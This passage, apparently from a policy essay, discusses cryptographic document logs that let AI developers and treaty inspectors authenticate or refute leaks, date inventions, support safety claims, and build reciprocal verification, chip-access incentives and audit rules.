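A log of office documents needs no such hardware. Backing up a year of records, at a million a day and 100 kilobytes each, would take 19 of the drives in Baker and colleagues' calculation and cost $1,710. Most of the money would go on engineers to connect every mail server and document store, guards for the auditing room, and lawyers to decide what the company may delete. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of those costs.

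### Exposing a forged leak

In return, an honest developer would get a way to rebut forgeries. Suppose somebody publishes a forged summary of training run 4127 that gives a total of twice the treaty limit, when the real total was half the limit. Without a log, the developer can only deny it. If the log reserves one entry for each run's final summary, the developer can open that entry in the auditing room and show inspectors the text it committed to months earlier. The genuine summary directly contradicts the forged one, so this defence works even if the developer logs few other documents.

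Most forgeries would be harder to refute. A forger could invent a memo with no reserved place in the log, or describe a secret run that never received a number. The developer could then show only that nothing in the log matches, which is persuasive only if the log is so complete that a genuine memo would almost certainly be in it.

A developer that logs half its records takes on much of the burden but gets little protection from forgeries. To get that protection, it has to log documents it would rather leave out and let outsiders measure what share of its records is logged.

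### Dating inventions and supporting safety claims

Companies could also use their logs to prove when a scientist wrote down an idea, the purpose that first interested Haber and Stornetta. Suppose a developer hires a rival's engineer in June, and the rival accuses it of stealing a training method. If the developer's log contains a March entry describing the method, the developer can open it for the judge. This would be good evidence that the engineer didn't bring the method, though not that the developer's staff invented it.

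Using early hashes to date inventions is a useful extra for a company, but a weak reason to join. These hashes are less useful in patent disputes now because the United States has generally favoured the first inventor to file over the first to invent since 2013. A company can also get dated hashes from a commercial time-stamping service without giving anything to a treaty inspector.

Developers could gain more from being able to support their safety claims. Harack argues that better verification would let them give outside auditors deeper access and make more credible claims about their models. Today the public often has to trust an evaluator's description of evidence it can't see. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models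 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and other unpublished data.

In a case like this, a developer could commit to the complete set of evidence on the day it showed it to the evaluators, and give them the root. A court or later reviewer could then confirm that a document was in the set and that nobody had changed it, though not that the developer had given the evaluators everything relevant. Once the research secrets in a document were out of date, the developer could publish it with its inclusion proof. Neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have proposed such a scheme.

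### Reciprocity between states

These gains may not persuade a developer to act alone. If an American company handed over hashes and a Chinese laboratory did not, only the American company would lose the ability to deny a true leak. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem with slowing AI development, which would put any laboratory that did it alone at too great a disadvantage.

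In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that verification can turn such deadlocks into workable compromises. Their example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became possible partly because of new ways to verify missiles. For AI logs, the two countries could start by exchanging only signed roots on the same day each week. If one side stopped, the other could stop too, and each would have given away very little.

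An equal exchange could still expose one side's developers more than the other's. Leaks are probably more common in a country with a free press and legal protection for whistleblowers, so more of its developers' leaked documents would be authenticated. Those developers could reasonably demand verification that doesn't depend on leaks, such as power sensors or chip inspections at the other side's data centres.

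On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers backed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and said the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

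The statement doesn't mention verification or logs, and employees' signatures don't commit their employers. The engineering firm Amodo connected it to verification in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, but Amodo builds verification equipment and would benefit from the funding. The firm is preparing a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification systems and publishes the results, including failures. Those results could help developers judge whether the spying risk is tolerable.

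### Access to chips and audit rules

Governments could also offer developers access to advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers four possible arrangements for governing advanced AI, from national rules to a joint project by the United States and its allies, and identifies chip access as a key incentive to take part in each. An exporting country could sell chips only to developers that deposited roots on schedule.

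Chip companies might welcome such a condition if it replaced a ban. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses as well as military ones. If inspectors could verify how buyers used the chips, American companies could sell more of them. A log of documents wouldn't be enough by itself, since it doesn't measure what the chips are doing. The offer of chips would also have little effect on a developer that already had enough or could buy them at home.

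Audit rules could apply to developers that don't need imported chips. According to a California State Senate press release, state lawmakers who had written AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on the leading developers in September 2026 to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development, with independent third parties to verify it. They wanted the companies to act immediately, without waiting for governments.

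Such a framework could require developers to deposit roots with the auditor. The auditor could then refuse to rely on any safety test unless the log showed that it started before its results were known. Illinois could attach a similar condition to the yearly audits it will require from 2028. Harack expects one verification system could serve company standards, national law and international agreements, which would reduce the cost of complying with each. If a treaty came later, a developer already logging for its auditor would also have dated commitments from before the treaty, which it couldn't create afterward.
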